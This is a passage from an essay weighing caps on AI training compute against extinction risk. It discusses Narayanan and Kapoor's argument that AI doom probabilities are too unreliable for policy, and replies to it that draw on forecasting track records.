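| Middle | 4 | 1% | 1% | **2%** | **24** | **20,004** |
| Loose | 0 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 50 | 50,000 |

The middle cap is now best for any loss above about 133, whereas in the original example the strict cap was best for any loss above about 667. When L is a million, the forgone benefits hardly matter, so the best cap is the one with the least total risk. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad and minimises its probability before considering anything else would also choose the middle cap.

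Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why slower technological progress might raise the total risk. Humanity spends longer exposed to the dangers of each level of technology, and people take longer to become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. But their result concerns progress in every sector at once, and they allow for exceptions when policy fails badly or faster progress causes catastrophes directly. A compute cap slows one technology, which supporters of the cap consider unusually dangerous, so the result gives only limited support to the claim that a cap would add risk.

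The best choice also depends on the invented figures. If the strict cap added less than 1.9 percentage points of risk instead of 3, it would again be the best choice for a large enough loss. When L is huge, small differences in total risk determine the best choice, even when nobody can estimate them to within a percentage point.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use these probabilities. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a tested theory. Astronomers use both to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. Extinction by AI has no close precedent and no theory to predict it, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put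 the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it at less than a hundredth of that. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

Track records also can't show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability, and another who knows them too but never reports less than 1%. Telling which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. They say a government that multiplies such probability estimates by a nearly infinite loss is repeating Pascal's wager. They also think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase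 the danger.

Disagreement on this scale would greatly change the cap. In the numerical model, dividing every value of F(x) by 100 has the same effect as dividing L by 100. If R starts at 10^4, the best cap rises from 20.2 to 23.1 under the normal curve, and from 16.4 to 23.0 under the double exponential. Forecasts of the lower tail are even less reliable, because no forecaster has a track record on whether the danger onset lies below 10^20 FLOP.

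But a government that declines to estimate the probability still has to choose a cap or choose to have none, and that choice implies something about the probability. By expected-loss reasoning, refusing a cap ten times stricter makes sense only if the tightening would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 1/R, or one in 10,000 if R is 10^4. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they claim that restrictions would increase the risk, and asks by how much. A reader of their essay wondered why a policy has to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

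The reply also defends forecasts of unusual events. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% two weeks before it happened, when some news outlets were still predicting that it would not. Trout and colleagues give an older example, in which insurers with very little data estimated that nuclear reactors would have a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the same period put the rate at once in 20,000. Informed judgement can evidently be good, but the two nuclear estimates differed fiftyfold, and only later experience showed which was closer, a check nobody could make on a forecast of extinction.

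Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That rule is sensible for most laws, because a government that waits too long can still act later. It is less persuasive for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to correct the mistake, although supporters of a cap would still have to show that it reduces the risk.

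Another reader pointed out that policymakers have to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and that they can't learn this from a single probability of AI doom. The tournament's forecasts have this limitation. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3%, they could still disagree about how much a cap at 10^24 FLOP would reduce that risk, and how much more a cap at 10^23 would reduce it.
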